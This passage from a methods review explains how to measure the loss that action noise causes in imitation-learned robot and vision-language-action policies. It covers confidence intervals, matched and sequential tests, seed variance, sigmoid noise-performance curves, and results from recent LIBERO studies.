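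Neither measure accounts for how hard the noise makes the task. Suppose a robot has to hold its hand over a target, and each action moves the hand by the commanded distance plus noise. A perfect controller cancels every past error, but it must choose its action before the next disturbance arrives, so the hand is always off by one step's noise. With a typical error of 1.5 cm along each axis, as $\sigma = 0.3$ produces in LIBERO, even the perfect controller would come within 1 cm of the target along one axis at only half of the steps. The excess loss corrects for this:

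$$E = \left[J_{\text{im}}(0) - J_{\text{im}}(\sigma)\right] - \left[J_{\text{ref}}(0) - J_{\text{ref}}(\sigma)\right].$$

The result depends on choosing a fair reference. Many robot policies learn from a teacher program that reads information only a simulator can supply, such as the exact position of an object. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, counted 23 such methods among 113 papers on robot hands. An imitator that works from camera images may lose more performance than its teacher because it sees less, regardless of how well it can recover. If the expert is a person operating the robot remotely, the tester can add noise to that person's commands, but people tire and adapt over a long test, so a scripted controller would be more consistent.

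Unequal clean scores also distort the excess loss. If an imitator falls from 40% to 20% and the expert from 98% to 78%, the excess loss is zero, yet the imitator has lost half of its successes and the expert only about a fifth. A table with all four scores lets readers see this difference.

### When runs still succeed

Noise can also change how a robot completes a task. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured the duration of successful episodes, the distance the hand and joints travelled, the total opening and closing of the gripper, and the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. For hand positions $x_t$ recorded every $\Delta t$ seconds over $T$ steps, the mean jerk is

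$$\frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3} \frac{\left\|x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t\right\|}{(\Delta t)^3}.$$

For each task, they averaged a measure over the successful episodes and calculated its percentage change from the undisturbed condition. They then took the median of these changes across tasks.

Their disturbances changed what the policy saw or the conditions it started from, not its actions, but the same measures apply to action noise. With a changed camera view, two VLAs, π0.5 and VLANeXt, had nearly the same success rates on one set of tasks, 69.7% and 68.0%. But in successful runs, π0.5 moved the gripper 37.8% more than with the original view and took 22.5% longer, while VLANeXt moved it 2.5% more and took 4.2% longer. One π0.5 run counted as a success even though the robot had dropped the bowl and picked it up again.

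Comparing only successful runs can bias the results. For example, a policy might succeed in 90 clean episodes, 70 of them directly in 10 seconds and 20 after a fumble in 16 seconds, for an average of 11.3 seconds. If noise makes all the fumbled attempts fail and slows the direct ones to 10.8 seconds, the average falls even though no successful run got faster. Higham and colleagues suggest that such selection may explain why successful runs became more uniform under some of their disturbances. Comparing only the starts from which both the clean and the perturbed run succeeded removes this error and gives an 8% slowdown in the example. Jerk comparisons also require a reference controller, because action noise shakes the hand however well the policy responds.

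### A worked comparison

Suppose the imitator succeeds in 90 of 100 clean episodes and 78 of 100 perturbed ones, while the expert succeeds in 98 and 94. The imitator loses 12 percentage points and the expert loses 4, so the imitator's excess loss is 8 points.

To see how much of this could be luck, the tester calculates a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If all the episodes are independent, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates in $n$ clean and $n$ perturbed episodes, the standard error of the loss is

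$$\mathrm{SE}(L) = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

For the imitator this is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.001716} = 0.051$, or 5.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 2 to 22 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For the excess loss, the four variances add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}(E) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(L_{\text{im}})^2 + \mathrm{SE}(L_{\text{ref}})^2} = \sqrt{0.002616 + 0.000760} = 0.058.$$

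| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% interval, 100 episodes per condition | 95% interval, 400 episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator's loss | 12 | 2 to 22 | 7 to 17 |
| Expert's loss | 4 | −1 to 9 | 1 to 7 |
| Excess loss | 8 | −3 to 19 | 2 to 14 |

With 100 episodes per condition, the imitator's loss is clearly above zero and the expert's is not. However, the interval for the excess loss includes zero, so the data do not establish that the imitator is more brittle than the expert. They also do not establish that the two are equally robust, because an excess of 19 points would fit the data too. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of changes to robot hardware, similarly notes that a failed significance test is not enough to call a disturbance harmless, because the experiment may only have been too small. To support such a claim, the tester could name a tolerable excess in advance,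 say 5 points, and require the whole interval to lie below it.

With 400 episodes per condition and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 2 and 14 points, which establishes an excess loss. Quadrupling the episodes only halves the interval's width. If the true success rates were those in the example, a tester would need about 410 episodes in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

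Running that many trials is easy in simulation but slow on hardware. Understanding Robots, a robotics website, reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to complete 160 trials on six robots. At that rate, the smaller version of the worked test would take about four days and the larger one 15. Published evaluations are often far smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten episodes per task and warns that this leaves a single task's success rate uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%. Only 70 of the 113 papers that Abuelsamen surveyed give the number of trials behind a reported rate.

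The simple formula breaks down for rates near 0% or 100%. Applied to the expert's 98 successes in 100 clean runs, it gives an interval of 95% to 101%. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its robot experiments, always stays within the possible range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

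where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. For the expert it gives 93% to 99%. It also shows how little a perfect score in a short test proves, since ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of 72%. The expert failed so rarely in the worked example that the intervals for its loss, and for the excess loss, are approximate.

### What matched starts add

The formula for $\mathrm{SE}(L)$ treats clean and perturbed episodes as independent. If they share the same starting states, a difficult layout tends to worsen both runs, and its effect cancels when the tester compares them. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) evaluates its policies on shared scenarios for this reason.

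Let $b$ be the number of starts from which only the clean run succeeds, $c$ the number from which only the perturbed run succeeds, and $N$ the total number of starts. Then

$$L = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(L) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose that both runs succeed from 75 of the imitator's 100 starts, only the clean run succeeds from 15, only the perturbed run succeeds from 3, and neither succeeds from 7. The success rates are still 90% and 78%, but the standard error drops from 5.1 to 4.1 points and the interval narrows from 2–22 to 4–20. If noise never turned a failure into a success, so that $b = 12$ and $c = 0$, the interval would be 6 to 18. If the outcomes of the two runs were unrelated, matching would not reduce the standard error.

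The same method works for the excess loss. For each start, the tester subtracts the expert's loss from the imitator's to get a number $D_i$ between −2 and 2. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose that from 5 starts the expert fails only with noise, that from 1 start it fails only without noise, and that its losses are unrelated to the imitator's. The interval for the excess loss is then −1 to 17 points, which is narrower than before but still includes zero. It would be narrower still if the same starts and noise sequences were difficult for both controllers.

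Matching improves precision more in real data. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a new policy with π0.5 on the 10,030 scenarios of LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, instructions and other conditions. The new policy alone succeeded in 661 scenarios and π0.5 alone in 484, a difference of 1.8 percentage points with a matched interval of 1.1 to 2.4. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to 0.8 to 2.7. An unmatched comparison would need about 2.2 times as many scenarios to be equally precise.

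*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) analyses matched episodes with two standard tools, the exact McNemar test and the paired bootstrap. The McNemar test uses only the starts where the clean and perturbed runs had different outcomes. If noise had no effect, each of these starts would be equally likely to favour either run, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur 0.8% of the time. The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the loss by repeatedly drawing starts at random with replacement, recalculating the loss each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results. For an excess loss, each draw must keep all four outcomes from a start together.

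### Stopping early

Robot time is expensive, so a tester may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after every episode and stopping at the first $p < 0.05$ raises the false-alarm rate far above 5%. Sequential tests correct for the repeated checks. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes one such test, STEP, which compares success rates with up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures.

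Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit for an unfinished task. Their method, N-SCORE, resembles a series of bets. The tester starts with $X_0 = 1$ and, after each pair of episodes, calculates

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left[1 + \xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\right].$$

In a noise test, $r_{1,n}$ is the clean score, $r_{0,n}$ is the perturbed score and $\xi_{n-1}$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which the method sets from earlier results. If noise doesn't lower the average score, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and report a loss when $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, each start from which only the clean run succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and each start with the opposite result halves it. The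 15 and 3 such starts in the example bring $X$ to 55, which is above the threshold. The same test works for the excess loss if $D_i/2$ replaces the difference in scores.

In robot data covering more than 6,500 rollouts, Snyder and colleagues found that stopping early reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with tests of a fixed length. Partial credit helped because it distinguishes a policy that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, while a success rate scores both as zero. Early stopping is better for detecting a loss than for measuring its size. A test is most likely to stop just after a run of unusually large differences, so the average tends to exaggerate the loss. A tester who wants to report the size of the loss should complete the planned number of episodes.

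### Rollouts and training seeds

More rollouts of one policy measure that policy more precisely, but they reveal nothing about how another training run would have turned out. If $S$ seeds each produce a policy, and the tester measures each policy's loss over $n$ independent episodes per condition, the variance of the average loss is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{v}{nS},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true loss between seeds and $v = p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)$. With one seed, increasing $n$ removes the second term and leaves $\tau^2$ untouched. The data also contain no information about $\tau$, since a standard deviation needs at least two values.

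Suppose policies trained from five seeds lose 4, 9, 12, 15 and 20 points, each measured over 400 episodes per condition. The mean loss is 12 points and the standard deviation is 6.0. Chance variation between rollouts would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.6, so most of the spread comes from differences between training runs. The 95% interval for the method's mean loss is $12 \pm 2.78 \times 6.0/\sqrt{5}$, or 4.5 to 19.5 points, where 2.78 replaces 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. Pooling the 2,000 episodes per condition as if they came from one policy would give an interval of 10 to 14 points, which is much too narrow. With three seeds and the same spread, the margin would be ±15 points. Adding seeds does not reduce the uncertainty in the expert's loss, which affects every seed's excess loss.

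Reinforcement learning studies commonly use three to ten training runs. To report results from so few, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately within each task and then combines the tasks. In their tests on Atari games, its intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three. They also advise calculating an interval directly for the difference between two scores. For a noise test, that means subtracting each seed's perturbed score from its clean score, then resampling those differences. Fixing the random seed, as some researchers have proposed, makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show whether another seed would do as well.

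To summarise many runs, some researchers prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean. For brittleness, though, the worst quarter may matter most, because an engineer could end up deploying one of those policies. With a handful of seeds, it is easy to report every loss.

Success rates sometimes vary little between training seeds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) trained each of two robot policies three times, and their success rates on LIBERO-Plus had standard deviations of about 0.4 points. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) found at most 0.7 points over five seeds on LIBERO-Plus and a related benchmark. But both papers measured success under altered scenes and instructions, and the drop in success caused by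 action noise could vary more. An engineer who only wants to know whether one policy is safe to install doesn't need to train other seeds.

### Common mistakes

If clean and perturbed runs begin from different start states, the perturbed runs can score lower even when noise has no effect. Suppose a policy succeeds from 95% of easy starts and 65% of hard ones, with or without noise. If 60 of 100 clean starts are easy but only 40 of 100 perturbed starts are, the expected success rates are 83% and 77%, and noise appears to lower the success rate by six percentage points.

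Testers also go wrong by choosing the noise level after seeing the results. If a tester runs independent tests at ten noise levels that have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one gives $p < 0.05$. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, guards against this if the tester counts every level tried. It is better to set the level from motion errors measured on the robot, or from a pilot test with the expert alone. If the imitator's results have guided the choice, the tester can confirm the performance loss on new starts, much as *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* bases its final decision on fresh scenarios.

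Severe noise causes floor effects, in which every policy fails and its loss equals its clean score. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one fault in how the robot executes its actions reduced 15 of the 17 policies to 5% success or less. OpenVLA fell from 64.6% to zero and the standard OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to zero. Absolute loss makes the newer OpenVLA-OFT look 32.5 points more brittle, but both models failed completely. Telling them apart would require milder noise, and testing several noise levels makes a floor easy to spot.

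Two scores can differ even when their intervals overlap. In the worked example, the interval for the imitator's success rate is about 84% to 96% in clean runs and 70% to 86% in perturbed runs. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between the two rates excludes zero.

Finally, researchers sometimes treat repeated evaluations of one trained policy as if they were separate training runs. *LeapBot-JAC* (2026) avoids this error by stating that its four rounds of 50 real-world trials per task are not independent training seeds. *ZERITH V2.5* is similarly careful about a choice between two versions of its policy. One version led by 0.51 points on LIBERO-Plus, less than the standard error of 0.7 points from rollouts alone. Each version was trained only once, so there was no way to estimate how much another seed would have changed the gap.

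## Measuring performance across noise levels

The performance loss at one noise level is a poor guide to the loss at levels on either side. Guo and colleagues found that the VLA π0 succeeded in 52.4% of episodes at an action noise of 0.05 and in none at 0.1, so testing only at 0.1 would not have shown how often the policy could still succeed at half that noise.

Testing at a single noise level can also make the less robust policy look better. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, then pushed the cart with a constant force from the second step of each episode. A policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored best under small forces but failed quickly as the force grew. One trained with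 proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed close to a perfect score up to 5 newtons. Every test episode began from the same state, so the force at which PPO overtakes SAC might be different for another starting state.

Testers can avoid both problems by measuring the score at several noise levels and plotting a noise-performance curve. Glossop and colleagues chose disturbances ranging from levels at which most or all policies succeeded to levels at which all failed.

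### Building the curve

Random replacement gives the most convenient scale because it runs from the policy's own actions at $p = 0$ to only random actions at $p = 1$, where the score is that of a random policy. Gaussian noise has no maximum level. If the simulator clips actions, a very large $\sigma$ makes the robot jerk between its limits, which is different from acting uniformly at random. A tester who uses Gaussian noise can raise $\sigma$ until the score stops falling, and run a random policy separately for comparison.

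Curves plotted against the fraction of actions replaced can't be compared directly with curves plotted against the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, because the conversion depends on the policy's actions. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the policy outputs 0. Replacing 27% of its actions with uniformly random ones causes the same root-mean-square error as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$. If the policy outputs 1, replacing 7% causes the same error, ignoring clipping.

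A policy that samples its actions at random still has noise in its behavior when the tester adds none. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compares policies evaluated with and without this built-in noise. The noise made little difference in tasks such as swinging up a pole or standing on two legs, but it made a pronounced difference for simulated humanoids, whose episodes end when they fall. The tester should use the same setting at every level of added noise.

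The tester first runs a few widely spaced noise levels to find where the score falls, then places most of the remaining levels in that range. Runs at different levels can share disturbances as well as start states. For Gaussian noise, the tester stores one random sequence and multiplies it by each $\sigma$. For random replacement, the tester stores, for every step, a random number $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and a spare random action, and uses the spare whenever $u_t < p$. Every replacement at a low level then recurs at all higher levels, which removes some of the chance variation between neighbouring levels.

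### D-REX and the decline of cloned policies

Researchers produced early curves of performance against noise for cloned policies while trying to learn rewards rather than to test robustness. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted a program to work out what a mediocre demonstrator was trying to do and then do it better. This requires examples of better and worse behaviour, which a person normally has to rank. Their method, D-REX, makes the worse examples by adding noise to a clone of the demonstrator.

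They cloned demonstrations from partly trained PPO policies, using one demonstration of 1,000 steps for each of two simulated robots (Hopper and HalfCheetah) and ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games. They then replaced the clones' actions with uniformly random ones at rising rates. The robots were tested at 20 rates from 0 to just below 1, with five rollouts at each, and the games at five rates, with 20 rollouts at each. With little noise, the clones generally scored about as well as the average demonstration. As the rate rose, their scores fell, with hardly any reversals, to the level of a random policy. The error bars show the spread between rollouts, not between clones trained with different seeds.

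Brown and colleagues also give a simple argument for the decline. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the clone picks the best action. If there are many actions to choose from, a random one is almost never the best, so the share of wrong actions is

$$1 - \beta(1-p).$$

For a clone with $\beta = 0.9$, this share rises from 10% without noise to 19% at $p = 0.1$ and 55% at $p = 0.5$. The argument relies on $\beta$ being the same in every state and on the states being independent, so it leaves out the way one mistake leads to the next. It also gives only the number of mistakes, and the return may not fall linearly with $p$ even though the number of mistakes rises linearly.

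D-REX ranks any rollout with less noise above any rollout with more. It fits a reward function to these rankings, then trains a new policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. Taking the best of three training runs, the new policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The rankings only have to be right on the whole for this to work. A rollout at $p = 0.30$ can easily outscore one at $p = 0.25$ by luck, so someone measuring brittleness should compare averages rather than single rollouts.

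### Fitting a sigmoid

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) proved in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, given three rollouts with different amounts of noise, D-REX's training objective is best satisfied when the middle one gets a return exactly halfway between the other two. If the other two had 0% and 100% noise, a middle rollout with 1% noise would therefore get the same return as one with 50%.

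To find the real relationship, they trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated control tasks and replaced growing shares of their actions. A four-parameter sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, described the results well:

$$J(p) = y_0 + \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(p - x_0)}}.$$

The midpoint $x_0$ is the noise level at which the score is halfway between the curve's upper and lower limits. The slope $k$ sets how sharply the score changes, and it must be negative for the score to fall as noise increases. The floor $y_0$ is the lower limit, and the height $c$ is the distance between the two limits. The curve only approaches these limits, so the clean score can be below $y_0 + c$, and the score under fully random actions can be above $y_0$.

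The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, was 0.996 with a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The Atari results are weaker evidence because they cover only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters will pass close to almost any five points that fall smoothly. The control tasks are a much better test because they had 20 levels.

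These policies were trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward until they stopped improving. The main results are for PPO, with similar plots for SAC and DQN in an appendix. The evidence for imitators is indirect. Chen and colleagues' reward-learning method assumes a sigmoid for an adversarially trained imitator and fits it to estimated rewards, because the true ones are unknown. The final reward functions correlated with the true reward at 0.94 to 0.97 on three simulated robots, which would be surprising if the assumed shape were badly wrong. But the reported sigmoid fits to true returns are all for reinforcement-learned policies.

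In the same study, Chen and colleagues used a noise scale on a physical robot arm that played table tennis. They controlled the arm through joint speeds and could not replace these with random speeds, so they added up to eight doses of Gaussian noise to the movement. Performance was clearly worse with eight doses than with none. This scale stops well short of fully random actions, as most scales for real hardware would have to.

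### How much noise trained experts tolerate

A curve of the expert's performance across noise levels shows how much of an imitator's decline is due to the task. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* contains nine such curves. They matter because the paper's theoretical guarantee compares an imitator with a noisy expert, and would be of little use if noise made the expert perform badly. The nine cases combine three tasks (the pendulum, lunar lander and two-legged walker) with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The experimenters took ready-trained policies from a public collection and added independent Gaussian noise at ten levels, averaging 40 episodes per level and repeating this with 20 random seeds. In at least seven cases, performance didn't drop significantly.

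The main text describes the largest noise as close to the radius of the action space, but the appendix lists values of $\sigma$ only up to 0.3. The lander and walker accept actions from −1 to 1 and the pendulum from −2 to 2, so the largest $\sigma$ was 30% of the radius in the first two tasks and 15% in the pendulum task. The flat curves therefore show that the policies tolerate noise up to at least $\sigma = 0.3$, but not where performance would start to fall. The 20 seeds varied the noise and the environment's randomness but not the policies, so each curve describes a single trained policy.

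The paper's explanation is that independent errors with an average of zero do not accumulate. This is incomplete, because uncorrected errors still cause a drift that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ steps. Probably the experts also correct their course, or the tasks tolerate small deviations. Whatever the reason, if an imitator of one of these seven experts lost much performance at $\sigma = 0.3$, nearly all of the loss would be excess loss.

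### Reading tolerance and area from a curve

Suppose the success rates of two policies follow sigmoids with height 1, floor 0 and $k = -15$, with midpoints at noise levels of 0.2 for policy A and 0.5 for policy B. Their clean scores are about 0.95 and 1.00, a difference few testers would notice. At a noise level of 0.3, they score 0.18 and 0.95. At 0.8 both have failed, and A has lost 95 points while B has lost 99, so B looks slightly more brittle even though it tolerates more noise.

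One way to summarise a curve is by its tolerance threshold, the highest noise level at which the policy still reaches a required score $y$. Solving the sigmoid for $p$ gives

$$p^* = x_0 - \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{c}{y - y_0} - 1\right).$$

For a required success rate of 80%, the second term moves the threshold 0.09 below the midpoint, to 0.11 for A and 0.41 for B. Another summary is the area under the curve from 0 to 1, which equals the average score if every noise level in that range is equally likely. It is 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B.

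Both summaries rank B higher because its curve lies above the other at every noise level. They can disagree when curves cross. The table adds policy C, whose performance falls steeply as noise increases, and policy D, whose performance falls gradually.

| Policy | Midpoint | Slope | Clean score | Score at 0.3 | Tolerance for 80% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
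| B | 0.5 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.5 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

C tolerates more noise than D before dropping below 80% success, but D has the larger area under its curve because it still succeeds sometimes at noise levels where C always fails. The curves cross at 0.38, where both succeed about 65% of the time. If the expected noise is below that point, C is the better choice for an engineer who needs a robot to work reliably. The full area favors D because it includes noise levels the robot may never encounter. Measuring the area over only the expected range corrects this. Between 0 and 0.3, the average success rate is 99% for C and 84% for D.

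The tester can compute an interval for either summary with the paired bootstrap, keeping each start's outcomes at all noise levels together.

### Where a sigmoid misleads

The threshold depends heavily on which noise levels are measured. Suppose a tester measures policy A only at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The success rate falls from 95% to 32% between the first two levels, so the 80% threshold lies between them. Interpolating with a straight line gives 0.06, while using the sigmoid gives 0.11. With 20 rollouts per level, the 32% also has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The area is less sensitive in this example, since joining the five points with straight lines still gives 0.20.

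A sigmoid can't represent a score that rises before it falls, which might happen if a little noise freed a stuck policy. The fitted curve would be flat at low noise and hide the improvement. Plotting the measured averages beside the curve makes the misfit visible.

Success rates can also fall in steps. If half of a benchmark's tasks become impossible at a noise level of 0.1 and the other half at 0.6, the average success rate stays at 50% in between, but a single sigmoid would show a gradual slope instead of this plateau. Fitting each task separately avoids the problem. Even where the success rate is flat, a robot's movements may change substantially, as Higham and colleagues found with altered inputs.

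Other tasks have no plateau. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and each random action has a 5% chance of causing a failure that the policy can't undo. The success rate is then $(1 - 0.05p)^{200}$, which falls fastest at $p = 0$ and drops to 61% at $p = 0.05$ and 37% at $p = 0.1$. A sigmoid can fit this decline closely, but only by using the tail of the S, with a midpoint below zero and a height far above 1. The fit would have a high $R^2$ but meaningless parameters. A similar problem occurs when the score falls in a straight line across the tested range, as it did when Glossop and colleagues applied random forces to the top of the pole.

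The scoring of unfinished episodes also changes the curve's shape. Hopper and the four-legged Ant normally stop collecting reward when they fall, so their return is almost proportional to how long they stay up. Chen and colleagues turned this rule off, so their results may not apply to the standard versions of those tasks. Glossop and colleagues divided each return by its episode's length, which reduces the penalty for falling early.

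When the points don't follow a sigmoid, the tester can join the measured averages with straight lines and read the threshold and area from the lines. This method needs more noise levels around the threshold, but it does not assume a shape for the unmeasured part of the curve.

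## Results for current robot policies

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much action noise reduces the performance of robot policies that learned from demonstrations. Two tested VLAs on LIBERO, one tested agents that follow directions through buildings, and one tested smaller policies trained by adversarial imitation. In all four, the researchers were also testing their own training method, so they had a stake in the result.

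### Action noise against camera and language changes

Guo and colleagues disturbed π0 in 17 ways. Five alter the robot's actions, with the settings given earlier. Six corrupt the camera images, for instance by blurring or rotating them, and three reword the instruction. The last three add irrelevant objects, vary the lighting and push the robot. The table gives success rates in per cent for π0 and for three versions that Guo and colleagues trained to be more robust.

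| Disturbance | π0 | Trained on action noise | Trained on altered inputs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Uniform noise, w = 0.04 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 31.4 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| Constant bias, 0.03 | 23.0 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Random extreme values, 5% | 52.7 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| Spikes, 5% | 51.7 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
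| Average of the five action disturbances | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Average of the six camera disturbances | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Average of the three instruction changes | 80.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |

Action noise lowered π0's success rate by an average of 52 points, compared with 33 for corrupted images and 15 for reworded instructions. Pushes of 200 newtons cut the success rate to 37.1%, while extra objects and altered lighting each lowered it by less than three points. Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

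That conclusion depends on how strong each disturbance was. The most damaging of the 17 was a camera fault that set a tenth of the pixels to an extreme value. π0 had a 20.8% success rate with that fault and 93.7% with motion blur. Milder pixel faults or stronger blur would have changed the camera average, and the averages for the other groups depend on disturbance strength in the same way.

Guo and colleagues try to make different disturbances comparable by expressing each as a percentage of the largest value allowed. On that scale, π0 failed completely at 5% action noise but withstood much larger camera noise. But equal percentages are not equally severe. A 5% error in a pixel's brightness is hard to see, and a network can average it out over thousands of pixels. An action has only about seven components, and a 5% error in one of them moves the hand half a centimetre at every step on LIBERO's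 scale. A reworded instruction has no natural percentage. To learn which fault matters most on a particular robot, an engineer would have to set each disturbance to the size that occurs on that robot.

The action-noise results are also hard to reconcile. π0 failed completely at a noise level of 0.1 in one experiment, yet it succeeded in 31.4% of episodes under Gaussian noise of 0.3. Uniform noise with a thirteenth of the Gaussian's standard deviation lowered its success rate by 32 points. If both kinds of noise were independent from step to step and used the same scale, the uniform noise should have done far less harm. The scale or timing of the noise may have differed between conditions. The ordering of the five noise types is therefore less reliable than the finding that π0 is sensitive to all of them.

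BYOVLA, an existing method that finds and replaces distracting parts of the camera image, raised π0's average under camera faults by four points but did not help against action noise. With BYOVLA, π0 averaged 43.6% under action noise, slightly less than without it.

OpenVLA did much worse than π0, with an average success rate of 17.7% over the five kinds of action noise. Guo and colleagues don't give a noise-free score alongside this figure, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from sensitivity to noise and how much from OpenVLA being a weaker policy to begin with. They also don't state how many simulated episodes each success rate covers.

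### How Guo's RobustVLA trains against noise

π0 generates an action by flow matching. It starts from random numbers, and the network predicts the direction in which to move them until they form an action. Training compares the predicted direction with the one that leads to the demonstrated action $A$, and the squared difference is the loss $\mathcal{L}(A)$. Guo and colleagues add a second term:

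$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}(A) + \max_{|\delta_i| \le 0.03} \mathcal{L}(A + \delta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ is a change to the demonstrated action. The program searches for the $\delta$ that makes the loss largest, taking three steps of 0.01 in the direction that increases it fastest and keeping every component within 0.03. The network then learns from the original action and the altered one together.

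No robot executes the altered action during this training, so the training data doesn't show where the error would have led. The method can make the policy's output less sensitive, but it adds no examples of recovering from an unfamiliar position. Guo and colleagues suggest that it works by discouraging overconfident predictions and by putting more weight on actions the network fits badly.

A third term trains the network to output the demonstrated action even when the image or instruction has been altered. An algorithm chooses the next alteration, favouring those that have recently raised the loss most and those it has rarely tried.

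The full method raised the average under action noise by 9 points and lowered the clean score by half a point. The gain was 19 points under constant bias and 5 to 8 points under each of the other four noise types. Constant bias shifts every component by 0.03, the largest change that training allowed. The gain was smallest under Gaussian noise, where a typical error is ten times as large. Doubling the training limit to 0.06 left the average under noise unchanged and reduced the clean score to 93.9%.

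Training on altered inputs alone also raised the action-noise average by 4 points, mostly through gains under constant bias. A policy that has learned to act consistently when images are rotated or shifted may cope better with a constant error in the hand's movement.

Guo and colleagues then tested the method on a physical arm with four tasks, such as picking up a bowl and placing bread on a plate. They fine-tuned each policy on 25 demonstrations per task, and every policy then succeeded in all its clean runs. They disturbed the actions by altering the motor calibration and interfering with the cable that carries the commands, and ran 10 trials per task for each group of disturbances. Across all four groups combined, their method beat the best alternative by 65.6 points, more than four times its advantage over π0 in simulation.

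The small number of demonstrations explains part of the gap between π0 and RobustVLA. In the bowl task, π0's success under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60% with 50 and 65% with 100, while RobustVLA's stayed between 92.5% and 95%. The added demonstrations closed almost half of the gap. These figures combine action noise with changes to images, surroundings and instructions, so they don't measure brittleness to action noise alone.

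### Policies trained offline and online

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same name for a different method in *RobustVLA: Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method uses reinforcement learning to improve a VLA that has already learned by imitation. They compared it with offline policies, trained only on recorded data, and with an online policy, which also practised in the simulator and learned from its successes and failures.

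They added Gaussian noise at three levels and ran 50 episodes of each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, or 2,000 episodes for each policy at each level. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Training | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Offline imitation | 53.6 | 39.2 | 11.7 |
| π0 | Offline imitation | 77.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Offline imitation | 87.4 | 52.3 | 20.7 |
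| RIPT-VLA | Imitation, then online reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 48.1 | 18.8 |
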